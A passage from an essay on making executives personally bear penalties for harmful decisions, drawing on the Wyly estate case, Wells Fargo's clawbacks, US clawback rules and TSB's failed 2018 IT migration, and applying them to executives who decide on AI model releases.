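Civil penalties usually lapse at death. The SEC sued the Texas businessman Charles Wyly in 2010, seeking a civil penalty and disgorgement, which means handing over the profits of wrongdoing. He died in a car accident in August 2011. The SEC accepted that the penalty claim had ended at his death and dropped it, but asked to continue the disgorgement claim against his executor.

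In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Wyly*, the executor argued that only compensatory claims survive a defendant's death, and that taking the money would punish an innocent family. Judge Scheindlin (2012) rejected both arguments. She held that disgorgement is a remedy, not a punishment, because it puts the estate where it would have been without the wrongdoing. Courts can already take the proceeds of securities fraud from innocent third parties who received them, and she saw no reason to treat heirs more leniently.

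The distinction became harder to defend in 2017, when the Supreme Court ruled in another case that disgorgement, as the SEC then used it, counted as a penalty for the purpose of time limits. Wyly's estate argued on appeal that the SEC's claim had therefore died with him (Mannion, 2017, *Wyly Estate, SEC Spar Over Whether Kokesh Ends Claims*), but later settled and withdrew its appeal. In 2020, the Supreme Court confined disgorgement to net profits and held that courts could not use it to impose a penalty. It restated those limits in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), where it unanimously held that the SEC need not show that investors lost money. Sripetch was alive, so the ruling does not settle what happens to estates, but a remedy confined to net profits is easier to describe as repayment.

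Ordinary claims for damages also generally survive the defendant's death. According to a leading treatise that Scheindlin quoted, courts have usually let even triple damages survive, on the theory that they compensate the victim. An estate can therefore owe more than the dead person gained, if someone can prove a loss and connect it to him.

An executive who carelessly releases an unsafe model has probably earned her salary lawfully, so there may be no stolen money to trace or recover. Victims could still seek damages from her estate if they could show that she was personally liable. A fine like the one on Loredan's heirs would probably fail in an American court if it were meant as punishment. A contract might work better, because debts generally survive the debtor. A company that wanted to recover pay after an executive's death, as Wells Fargo did from living executives, could write a duty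 to repay into her pay agreement and say that it binds her estate.

### The ban on corruption of blood

Under English common law, a person convicted of treason forfeited all his property and suffered "corruption of blood", which meant he could neither inherit property nor pass it on. If a traitor died before his own father, the traitor's son could not inherit from the grandfather, because the son's claim ran through the traitor. Article III of the US Constitution bans corruption of blood for treason and allows forfeiture only during the offender's life.

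After the Civil War began, Congress passed a law to confiscate rebels' property. Justia's *Corruption of the Blood and Forfeiture* explains that, because of the constitutional rule, the government could sell only the right to use a rebel's land during his lifetime, and his children inherited the land when he died.

In his 1833 *Commentaries on the Constitution*, the Supreme Court justice Joseph Story set out the traditional case for punishing a traitor's heirs. A man willing to risk his own life by committing treason might hold back out of love for his children, and his relatives would have a strong reason to restrain him. Story did not deny that this might work, but he objected that it was a "posthumous punishment" of people who had done nothing, and that it would turn them against their government. He added that in other countries the chance to share the accused person's property had encouraged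 people to bring charges of treason. This last objection applies to any review whose costs or rewards are paid from what it collects.

The clause covers only treason, so it does not protect the estate of a fraudulent or reckless executive. Nor does it give heirs a right to inherit money the dead person owed to someone else. In 1790 Congress extended the ban to other federal crimes by statute, and versions of that statute remained in force until 1984. Modern forfeiture laws mostly avoid the problem by taking particular property connected with a crime instead of everything the offender owned. One exception the Congressional Research Service points to is a law that allows the government to seize all the assets of people who plan or commit certain acts of terrorism. Courts have barely discussed how that law fits with the older tradition.

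England gave up corruption of blood later than its former colonies. Parliament abolished it for most crimes in 1814 and for treason and murder in 1870, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Punishment of Treason Clause*.

### Money that has already left the estate

A claim that survives the defendant's death can recover only the assets the claimant can find. Charles Wyly and his brother Sam used offshore trusts to trade secretly in the shares of companies whose boards they sat on, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. After a jury found against them in 2014, the SEC asked the court to freeze their assets. Before the judge ruled, Sam filed for bankruptcy, and Charles's widow did the same four days later.

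In *Final Judgment as to Defendants Samuel E. Wyly and Donald R. Miller* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2015), Scheindlin ordered Charles's estate to pay $101.2 million, including $37.8 million in interest. The SEC had also brought claims against more than a dozen relatives because they might be holding the proceeds. More than eight years after Charles's death, the court's *Amended Final Judgment as to Defendant Donald R. Miller, Jr* (2020) cut the amount the estate owed to $10 million and dismissed the claims against his side of the family. The family did not keep the whole difference, because the rest of the money held by the court went towards a settlement with the tax authorities.

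The Wylys' trusts held money that the SEC could connect to a fraud. Lawfully acquired wealth that an executive gives away early is harder to recover. Creditors can undo a gift if the giver made it to cheat them or if it left her unable to pay her debts, but in most American states they have only about four years to do so. An executive who puts shares into an irrevocable trust for her children while she is solvent, and long before anyone has a claim against her, has probably put the shares beyond creditors' reach.

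Suppose the executive with $50 million in the earlier example moves $30 million into such a trust. The most a reviewer could collect falls to $20 million, and the expected value of a penalty in ten years' time falls from $9.2 million to $3.7 million. Her children still get the money. People with large fortunes often make such gifts anyway to reduce tax, so she could do it without any thought of a future inquiry.

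## Wells Fargo: taking back pay after a scandal

When a sales scandal at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, became public in September 2016, the bank still owed its senior managers tens of millions of dollars in shares and options. Its directors cancelled many of those awards, commissioned an investigation and later demanded the return of some pay the managers had already received. No court ordered this, and neither of the federal clawback laws applied.

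### Sales targets and unauthorised accounts

The scandal began in the Community Bank, the division that ran Wells Fargo's branches. Its managers wanted sales to grow every year and customers to hold more products, such as checking accounts and credit cards. According to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by Wells Fargo's independent directors, the division's leaders often knew their targets were out of reach. People called the targets "50/50 plans" because managers expected only half the regions to meet them.

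The bank ranked regions and branches daily and monthly, and a campaign called Jump into January raised daily targets at the start of each year. Some bankers delayed opening accounts in December so that the sales would count in January. Others opened accounts that customers had not requested. The bank eventually estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might be unauthorised. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division from 2007, kept the January campaign going until 2013. One witness told the investigators that Tolstedt was "scared to death" of what ending it would do to the year's sales.

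The bank's own data contained a warning. In 2005, customers put money into about 90% of their new checking and savings accounts, but by 2012 the figure was below 80%. A fall lasting years suggested that staff were selling accounts customers did not want, though it did not prove fraud, since people leave accounts empty for many reasons. The figure recovered after 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of its targets and gave the problem more attention, and passed 95% by 2016.

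Wells Fargo usually dismissed employees it caught in sales misconduct, about 5,300 of them between January 2011 and March 2016. The bank made its first large cuts to executives' pay only after it settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney on 8 September 2016. The penalty was $185 million (6abc, *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings*, 2017).

### Assigning blame in a decentralised company

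The independent directors set up a committee of four on 25 September 2016. The committee's law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, and a forensic consultancy had unrestricted access to the relevant account and personnel systems. Management saw none of the findings until two days before publication in April 2017. Few outside reviewers could expect this much access, but the investigators could not compel Tolstedt to talk, and she declined an interview on her lawyer's advice.

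They had to assign blame in a company whose motto for division heads was "run it like you own it". The Community Bank had its own risk managers and personnel staff, who answered mainly to its own leaders. The chief risk officer of the whole bank depended on the division's risk officer for information, and could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt to act. Lawyers dealt with complaints one at a time. The personnel department had records of the dismissals but could not combine them, and the auditors tested controls without asking why so many employees were breaking the rules. Until 2015, many in these roles also believed that customers had not been harmed, because they counted only fees and penalties as harm.

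Knowledge was scattered widely, and the directors blamed the structure, but they also judged individuals by what each knew and had the power to do. They were harshest on Tolstedt, who was responsible for the sales goals, resisted scrutiny and, with her risk officer, kept the number of dismissals from the board. They did not think she wanted employees to cheat. More likely, she wanted to be free to deal with the problem in her own way.

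John Stumpf, the chief executive and chairman, had championed the sales culture and the independence of the divisions. The directors faulted him for leaving the problem to Tolstedt, whom he admired, even as the evidence got worse. Eight other senior leaders lost pay because the directors held the leadership collectively responsible. One was Tim Sloan, Stumpf's successor as chief executive, although the directors considered his direct involvement limited. The directors treated Community Bank leaders differently if they had challenged the sales goals in good faith. This matters for deterrence, because a manager who expects to lose the same amount whether or not they object has no financial reason to do so.

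The directors were also judging their own supervision. The committee included the board's chair and vice-chair. Another member, Enrique Hernandez, chaired the board's Risk Committee, according to a California State Assembly paper. The directors admitted that they should have centralised risk control sooner, demanded more detailed plans from management and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report still failed, largely because so little of it dealt with the board's own role.

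Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended opposing 12 of the 15 directors, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. Shareholders re-elected all 15, some narrowly. Venice had a similar weakness, because the nobles who judged a dead doge had probably sat on the councils that shared his decisions.

The directors defended themselves by saying that management had misled them. In May 2015, for example, the Risk Committee asked how many people the whole Community Bank had dismissed over sales practices. The presentation it received included a figure of 230 dismissals but left out the much higher total. Even so, management had listed sales practices as a "noteworthy risk" since February 2014, and the full investigation began only after the settlements made the scandal public.

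### What the executives lost

Most of what the bank took from the executives was pay they had not yet received. In September 2016, Stumpf agreed to give up about $41 million in unvested shares, which he would have received later. In April 2017, the board decided to recover about $28 million that it had paid him in March 2016 under a 2013 award. Tolstedt lost $19 million in unvested shares in September 2016 and options worth about $47.3 million in April 2017.

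Wells Fargo (2017) described both April measures as clawbacks. Only Stumpf's $28 million fits the strict definition, because Tolstedt had not exercised her options and so had nothing to hand back. The bank said it took more than $180 million in total from its executives. Stumpf's repayment was less than a sixth of that, so most of the total was malus.

The table adds what the two paid in later regulatory and criminal cases.

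| | Stumpf ($ million) | Tolstedt ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Awards cancelled | 41 | 66.3 |
| Pay returned to the bank | 28 | 0 |
| Later penalties, fines and repayments | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 89 | 88 |

The bank reported paying Stumpf about $19.3 million for 2015 and Tolstedt about $9 million. At those rates, it took back about three and a half years' pay from him ($69 million) and about seven from her ($66.3 million). Press estimates in 2016, before the April clawback, valued the shares, pension and deferred pay that Stumpf still held when he left at about $130 million. By that measure, the bank took roughly 40% of what he had accumulated there.

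The penalty is harder to compare with what Stumpf gained from the misconduct. At a Senate hearing in September 2016, Elizabeth Warren calculated that his shares in the bank had risen in value by more than $200 million during the scandal. Much of that rise had nothing to do with false accounts, since bank shares in general recovered strongly after the financial crisis. But if the sales culture accounted for even half of it, he gained more from the misconduct than he lost in the penalty.

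Regulators took much longer than the board. In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that Stumpf had accepted a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from banking. He paid the SEC another $2.5 million that November. Tolstedt agreed in 2023 to pay the OCC $17 million and accept a ban. She also paid about $4.9 million to settle with the SEC. In January 2025, the OCC ordered the Community Bank's former risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, to pay $10 million and banned her too, though she could challenge the order in court.

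Tolstedt was the only senior executive to face a criminal charge. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination by hiding information from examiners, including the number of employees who had lost their jobs. She was not charged for setting impossible sales targets, which was not a crime. In September 2023 a judge sentenced her to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for a year in prison.

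The board made its final decisions a little over three years after allegations of misconduct peaked at the end of 2013, and Tolstedt was sentenced almost ten years after the peak. At the 5% discount rate used earlier, a penalty in three and a half years counts for 84% of its face value. The wait also weakened the OCC's bans, because both executives had retired long before and probably gave up little or no future income.

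### The two federal clawback laws

Wells Fargo's directors relied on the bank's own policies and pay agreements to take back pay. The two main federal clawback laws apply only when a company restates, or corrects, financial statements it has already published. Wells Fargo never had to do that over the false customer accounts, which earned it very little. It initially refunded customers only about $2.6 million in fees. The SEC's cases against Stumpf and Tolstedt concerned misleading claims about how many products each customer held, a sales statistic that does not appear in a company's financial statements.

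Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Section 304 applies when a company must restate its accounts because misconduct led it to break financial reporting rules. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts first came out, plus any profit they made from selling the company's shares in those months. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2016 that they must repay even if the misconduct was not their own. Only the SEC can enforce the section.

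Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made companies themselves responsible for recovering pay. It directed the SEC to make stock exchanges require every listed company to adopt a clawback policy. The SEC did not finish the regulation, Rule 10D-1, until October 2022, and companies had until December 2023 to comply. A company that fails to adopt or follow a policy can lose its listing.

Rule 10D-1 covers all of a company's current and former executive officers, whether or not anyone committed misconduct. If the company has to restate its accounts because of an error, it must recover the extra incentive pay that these officers received because of the error in the previous three financial years. Suppose an executive received a $10 million bonus based on reported revenue, but the corrected revenue would have earned her only $6 million. She must return $4 million even if she had nothing to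 do with the mistake. The company cannot cancel the penalty by reimbursing her or paying for insurance against the loss.

The rule applies only to pay that depends on a financial measure, such as revenue, profit or the share price. It excludes salaries and shares that an executive earns just by staying at the company. It also takes back only the excess, so in the deterrence condition the penalty S never exceeds the gain B.

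An unsafe AI release would trigger neither law. If a developer released a model without adequate testing, and people were hurt and the share price halved, its executives could still keep all their bonuses as long as the accounts were accurate. They could, however, lose millions over a harmless error in how the company recorded its subscription income.

Congress did consider the wider problem in banking. Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, section 956, told regulators to restrict pay that encourages excessive risk at financial institutions. They proposed in 2016 that the largest ones be able to recover pay for seven years after it vested if an executive's misconduct caused significant harm, but they never adopted that proposal. (British regulators do require banks to be able to recover bonuses for misconduct and failures of risk management.)

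### Policies that companies write for themselves

A company can fill the gap with its own policy. It can decide which events trigger recovery, such as misconduct, a failure to supervise or serious damage to its reputation. It can also include managers below the top rank and cover the salaries and time-based shares that Rule 10D-1 leaves out. In 2020, for example, Goldman Sachs announced that it would recover or withhold about $174 million from current and former executives over the bank's role in the looting of 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund. Some of them, including the chief executive at the time, had not been involved.

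These policies usually allow the board to recover pay but don't require it. Directors may not want to antagonise a chief executive they chose, or to admit publicly that something went wrong under their supervision. In 2023 the US Justice Department began a three-year pilot programme to encourage companies to recover pay. A company that settled a criminal case could reduce its fine by the amount of pay it recovered from wrongdoers. This incentive applied only once prosecutors were involved.

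The company also has to set the terms before it grants the pay, because it generally cannot add conditions to an old award without the executive's consent. In California, where many AI companies are based, labour law bars employers from taking back wages they have already paid. That could make it legally easier to cancel unvested shares than to recover a cash bonus.

An AI developer could use this method without waiting for Congress. It could, for instance, make some of its executives' unvested shares depend on whether they ran every test its safety framework required before a release. Investigators could check this in the records, whether or not the model had harmed anyone yet.

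### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The SEC began reconsidering its executive pay rules in 2025. Several panelists complained to the agency that the clawback requirements caused companies significant difficulties, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). The SEC published its proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), on 13 November 2026. It concerns what companies tell investors about pay, and would focus that information on the chief executive and chief financial officer. The duty to have a clawback policy comes from an act of Congress, so the SEC cannot abolish it alone.

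The existing disclosure rules remain in force while the SEC takes comments. If the SEC adopted the proposed rules in 2027, most companies would not have to follow them until 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

A separate proposal from May 2026 could matter more for newly listed AI companies. It would require the fullest pay disclosure only from large companies, based on a threshold of $2 billion in publicly held shares and a "seasoning period" of 60 months, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure*. If companies had to pass both tests to count as large, a developer worth more than a trillion dollars could give investors less detail about its executives' pay for its first five years on the market. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell how much pay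 a clawback could recover.

### What a clawback could reach at Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Because it is listed on Nasdaq, it must have a clawback policy triggered by an accounting restatement. It is unclear whether its pre-listing filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), discloses a broader clawback policy, such as one triggered by a breach of its safety framework. No federal rule requires a broader policy.

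The mandatory policy may not reach much of the pay of Anthropic's founders, even after a restatement. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each earn a salary of $1.4 million. In 2026 each also received options and stock units worth about $505 million if the company is worth $2 trillion. The stock units vest quarterly over several years, provided the Amodeis stay, and Rule 10D-1 doesn't cover pay that depends only on staying. Section 304 would cover Dario's share-based pay, because he is chief executive, but not Daniela's identical awards.

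Elon Musk's pay at SpaceX, which also develops AI models, includes two awards totalling 1.3 billion shares that, according to Gerut, depend partly on the company's market value. Rule 10D-1 treats the share price as a financial measure, so it would probably apply to these awards. An accounting error that inflated the share price could therefore cost Musk far more than the Amodeis. An unsafe release would cost none of them anything under either law.

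A voluntary policy could reach the Amodeis' unvested stock units, which would be worth much more than Wells Fargo took from anyone. But at the same $2 trillion valuation, each founder's whole stake would be worth about $30 billion. Cancelling every option and stock unit granted in 2026 would cost a founder about 1.7% of that, compared with the roughly 40% that Stumpf lost. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge is not legally binding, but if they keep it, they will have less to gain personally from a rushed release, and a reviewer will have less to take back.

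The directors would decide whether to use such a policy. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of them, which should make the board more independent than those of most founder-run companies. But Daniela Amodei chairs the board and Dario sits on it. The founders also control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" that Nasdaq does not require to have an independent pay committee.

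Anthropic's directors would at least find it easier than Wells Fargo's to work out who made a decision. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that, under the company's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on risk assessments and the release plans that follow from them. In some cases the board and the trust must also approve the risk report, so directors would again be reviewing a decision they had shared. Sharma recommended that AI companies name anyone who overrides a pause, record the reasons before the release and set clear consequences for unauthorised overrides. He also suggested that, before a launch, finance chiefs work out how a 90-day delay would affect executives' pay. If executives would lose their bonuses over a delay, the company is paying them to release on time, and a clawback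 would have to outweigh that incentive too.

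## TSB: a failed software launch and the manager held responsible

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform over one weekend. On the Monday, only about 10% of attempts to log in to its internet bank succeeded. The decision to go live resembles an AI release decision more closely than anything at Wells Fargo does. Managers had to judge from test results whether a complex system was ready, and the company had already announced a date. Unlike Wells Fargo's directors, British regulators also had a record, filed in advance, of which manager was responsible for what.

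### A date chosen before the plan

Lloyds Banking Group spun off TSB in 2014 but continued to run its computer systems. TSB could stay on the Lloyds platform until 2024, but the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save money by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own platform, Proteo. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the British version with 85 subcontractors. The fullest account of what followed is the *Final Notice* (2022) issued to TSB by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks.

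Sabadell wanted the move finished by the end of 2017, and TSB planned backwards from that date. TSB later acknowledged that its November 2017 target had been a "forcing mechanism" to make people work quickly, and "based on very little information". It abandoned the target in September 2017. Nine days later, almost a month before its board approved a new plan, TSB announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018.

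The new plan was also optimistic. In September, outside consultants had calculated that, at the current rate, the platform would not pass all its user tests until May 2018, or the end of February if TSB cut the number of tests. The new plan called for finishing nearly all of a similarly reduced set by Christmas, and TSB fell behind schedule within a month.

The plan included 15 guiding principles to limit the risk, and TSB departed from three of them to keep its April date. It ran different kinds of tests at the same time instead of in sequence. It held dress rehearsals without first completing a clean trial transfer of the data. It also dropped a separate phase for rerunning earlier tests on the updated code, although it reran some of them during other work.

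Meanwhile, delaying the move became harder. TSB learned in January that it had to move by June to keep its existing method of calculating how much capital it needed, so missing that deadline would cost it money. In February, Sabadell told investors that the move would happen on 21 April, which meant any delay past that date would be public. TSB maintained throughout that it would not go live until it was ready.

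### The test that left out a data centre

The platform ran in two data centres at once, so that either could take over if the other failed. TSB had intended to test both together under a heavy load, and a testing committee confirmed the plan on 28 February 2018. SABIS then proposed testing only one, because testing both would have taken cash machines and other services already on the platform offline for three or four hours. TSB's IT department agreed informally. Nobody took the decision back to the committee, recorded it or reported it to more senior managers.

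The department had some reason to expect that two data centres would easily carry a load that one could carry alone. But this assumed that engineers had set up both centres correctly, and they had not. After the launch, a customer could log in through one centre and have the next request sent to the other, which had no record of the login. The app then reported that the session had expired.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, concluded in its *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB that the full test would probably have revealed the problem. The PRA said more cautiously that TSB had lost an opportunity to find it. The department had considered the few hours' disruption that the test would certainly cause, but had not identified any risk in skipping it.

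### What the board knew

On 10 April the board voted to give Lloyds notice, which ended TSB's right to fall back on a copy of the old platform. None of the executives had yet signed the statements confirming that their departments were ready. Once the data had moved, going back would be practically impossible, so the launch was more like publishing a model's weights than updating a chatbot.

TSB's internal risk team had stopped its oversight two days earlier at the request of the executive committee, which did not want it to distract staff or raise new problems they had no time to solve. In its final opinion, the team still supported the launch but noted "only a few gaps" in its reviews. The gaps included load testing, and the board does not appear to have discussed them specifically.

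The final report on load and performance testing arrived on the afternoon of 17 April, the day before the board was due to decide. It was 65 pages long, and executives received a two-page summary at 5.19 pm. The full report disclosed that the tests had used one data centre, but presented this as a reason to expect better performance after the launch.

The board met on 18 April with a 972-page memo recommending that TSB proceed. Eight essential functions still had to pass their tests or have a workaround, and four of the twelve executives' statements were unfinished. The board approved the launch on condition that managers resolved these issues, and a committee of directors gave the final authorisation.

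The PRA had raised concerns on 8 March, 4 April and 13 April. In its last message, it asked TSB to explain clearly what risks it was accepting and why it was accepting them. TSB's directors were satisfied that they had dealt with these points, and the PRA did not stop the launch. The PRA later judged a decision it had followed closely, much as Wells Fargo's directors judged conduct that occurred under their own supervision.

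### The damage and the dispute over blame

The data moved successfully, but many customers could not use it. On the first Monday, 59% of attempted payments through the internet bank failed, and customers whose calls got through to the telephone system waited about 90 minutes. Others went to branches, where the equipment was also failing. Several hundred customers had problems with their data, and some could see other people's accounts. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The whole episode cost the bank about £330 million, according to QA Financial, a news site about software testing in finance.

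TSB's board commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and published the firm's 262-page review in November 2019. The lawyers concluded that neither the platform nor SABIS had been ready. They found more than 2,000 defects at launch, while the board had heard of about 800, QA Financial reported. They criticised the board for not putting "common sense" challenges to executives and called the IT chief's assessment that the bank was ready "ill-judged", according to Williams (2019) in The Independent. TSB had also assessed SABIS less rigorously because both companies belonged to the same group, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*.

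TSB (2019) disputed parts of the review. It said the directors had relied on nine successful rehearsals and earlier transfers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers, and that nothing they saw had suggested disruption on this scale. Paul Pester, the former chief executive, complained that the decision to test one data centre "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board", as quoted in Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019). He blamed SABIS, but the PRA found that TSB's own IT department had accepted the proposal.

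The directors' defence is reasonable on that test, because nobody had presented it to them as a risk. It is weaker on the schedule, because they knew that the work was late, that TSB had departed from its own principles and that executives were still finishing their statements.

The review had limits as evidence. TSB gave the lawyers more than 2.8 million documents and had no editorial control, but they met obstacles in analysing the defects, according to Tech Monitor. The FCA made only limited use of their work. In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling.

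### How the Senior Managers Regime works

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime in March 2016, after regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for the failures of the 2008 financial crisis. A bank must get approval for each person who takes a senior role and file a statement of that person's responsibilities. It also keeps a map of how the senior managers' responsibilities fit together.

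Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, held one of these roles from the day the regime began. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to him, his statement made him responsible for "designing and managing the Migration Programme". He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had run before he joined TSB in 2015. TSB's internal risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable.

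Under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business complies with the regulators' requirements, but they are not automatically liable when something goes wrong there. The PRA asked whether Abarca's conduct fell within the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position. This test is close to the negligence standard that Shavell analysed, so it can influence even a manager who could never pay for a £330 million failure.

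The regulator has to prove its case. Parliament planned to reverse the burden of proof, so that when a bank broke a rule, the senior manager responsible would have to show they had taken reasonable steps. It dropped the idea in 2016, before regulators had used it. Regulators can still act against a manager when the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, but they must show that the manager failed to do what someone in that position could reasonably be expected to do. This statutory duty exists alongside the conduct rules, and the PRA relied on a conduct rule against Abarca.

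Reforms in 2026 reduced the paperwork but kept this basic structure. Most of the changes took effect on 24 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026). For example, a bank that needs a temporary senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval, instead of 12 weeks to obtain it. The law firm HFW (2026) notes that the conduct rules also apply to the temporary manager, so someone is still accountable during a vacancy. A second phase of reform requires changes to legislation.

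### What Abarca did wrong

On 5 April 2018, SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS did not expect them to cause concern. It added that three of its four most critical subcontractors had confirmed their readiness. It had asked them to do so only the day before, and it did not pass their letters on to TSB at the time. Most of their assurances came with a list of tests or tasks still to do.

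Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had examined what its subcontractors told it. On 17 April he signed a statement for the board. Its one paragraph about SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The letter was in an electronic archive of evidence but not in the board's papers, so the directors depended on his description of it.

The PRA found that Abarca had breached Conduct Rule 2 by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS adequately. He relied too heavily on the letter and failed to ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with the services that had moved to the platform early. The PRA did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the original launch.

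The PRA looked for any money he had made from the breach and found none. It started with a fine of £116,600, which was 15% of his £777,357 pay for the 2017–18 tax year, and saw no need to raise it as a deterrent. A 30% discount for settling reduced the fine to £81,620.

### Deferral, malus and clawback

British banks must also hold back part of the bonuses of material risk takers, who are senior managers and other employees whose decisions could seriously harm the bank. Small banks and lower-paid risk takers are exempt from some of the rules. Malus applies until a deferred bonus vests, and clawback applies after that. Under the PRA's *PS21/25*, a set of reforms published in October 2025, executives receive their deferred bonuses sooner.

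| | Before the 2025 reforms | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferral, higher-paid senior managers | 7 years | 4 years |
| Minimum deferral, other material risk takers | 5 years | 4 years |
| When higher-paid senior managers' deferred pay can start to vest | Year 3 | Gradually from the award |
| Minimum deferred from a £1 million bonus | £600,000 | £468,000 |

The last figure follows from a new formula. Banks must defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that.

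If the deferred money vests in equal yearly instalments, a senior manager with a £1 million bonus now has £117,000 left unvested after three years, compared with £480,000 under the old rules. The PRA defended the four-year minimum with its own analysis, which showed that 70% of bad outcomes in recent years had come to light within four years of the decision. The other 30% emerged later, when malus could no longer reduce the bonus for the year of the decision.

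Clawback lasts longer. Since 2016, rules have required banks to be able to recover a senior manager's bonus for seven years after awarding it, or up to ten if an investigation is under way. The 2025 reforms appear to keep these periods for senior managers, since the PRA cited "enhanced clawback periods" as one reason it could accept shorter deferral. The period will shorten for some other material risk takers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *UK bankers remuneration reform*.

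The PRA also expects banks to stop a bonus from vesting while they or a regulator investigate the recipient. Investigations are slow, so without such a freeze, a bonus awarded to Abarca in early 2018 with four years' deferral would have vested in full about a year before his fine. Unlike the two American clawback laws, none of these rules depends on an error in the company's accounts. Banks must now also consider cutting the pay of those further up the management chain after a bad outcome, though they decide how much.

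### Was one fine enough?

The case shows that a regulator can hold an individual responsible for a complex launch. TSB had several layers of committees, a large supplier and 85 subcontractors, and everyone could plausibly have blamed someone else. But the documents already named Abarca as the person in charge of SABIS, so the PRA did not have to work that out afterwards. It only had to show what he should have checked before he signed, not that he alone had caused the crash.

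But the PRA did not fine Abarca for the decision to leave one data centre out of the test, which probably did more to cause the crash than the weak letter. A better letter may not have helped, since SABIS might honestly have repeated that everything was in order. Abarca was responsible for the IT department that accepted the proposal, but the PRA built its case on his own supervision of SABIS and the assurance he gave the board. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, wondered whether a future case might hold a senior manager liable for their subordinates' failings.

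This creates an awkward incentive to decide informally, because a regulator can test a signed statement but may find no one to blame for an informal decision. The PRA faulted the bank for failing to record the decision, but TSB's shareholder bore the cost. A regime of this kind works better if a named person is in breach when the record is missing.

The fine was a weak financial deterrent. It came to about 10.5% of a year's pay and arrived almost five years after the launch. At the 5% discount rate used earlier, it was worth about £64,000 on the day Abarca signed, or roughly a month's pay, if he was certain of being fined. If he put the chance at 30%, the expected cost was about £19,000. By comparison, Pester told a parliamentary committee in May 2018 that he would give up a £2 million bonus linked to the move. An executive with that much at stake in a launch would have little reason to fear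 a fine of Abarca's size.

The PRA might answer that Abarca had not profited from the breach, so there was no gain for the fine to outweigh. That is right if B, the private gain in the deterrence condition, includes only profit. But a manager who delays a launch for a second time risks his reputation and perhaps his job, and £81,620 is small compared with either. The PRA also published a detailed account of Abarca's mistakes, which names him and which any future employer can read, and this was probably a worse penalty than the fine. British regulators bar firms from paying such fines for their staff, so TSB could not indemnify him.

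No other TSB executive or director is known to have paid a regulatory fine over the launch. That may be fair to people who relied on a colleague's assurance, but it gives future directors little reason to ask for the original letter when they are given only a paragraph about it.

On 27 April 2022, six years after the regime began, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes, which expected more fines within two years. Only a handful of senior managers have faced a public penalty. The best-known is Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom the two regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban and a further fine of £1.1 million for his part in misleading the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

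As with the Venetian inquisitors, a low number of cases does not by itself show that the regime fails to deter, or that a manager can expect to escape after a public disaster, when an investigation is much more likely than in an ordinary year. But Staley's cases concerned his personal conduct, which is easier to judge than whether a technical system was ready. Abarca's fine, about 38 days' pay, is the closer precedent for an executive deciding whether to launch.

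## What studies find about clawback and executives' behaviour

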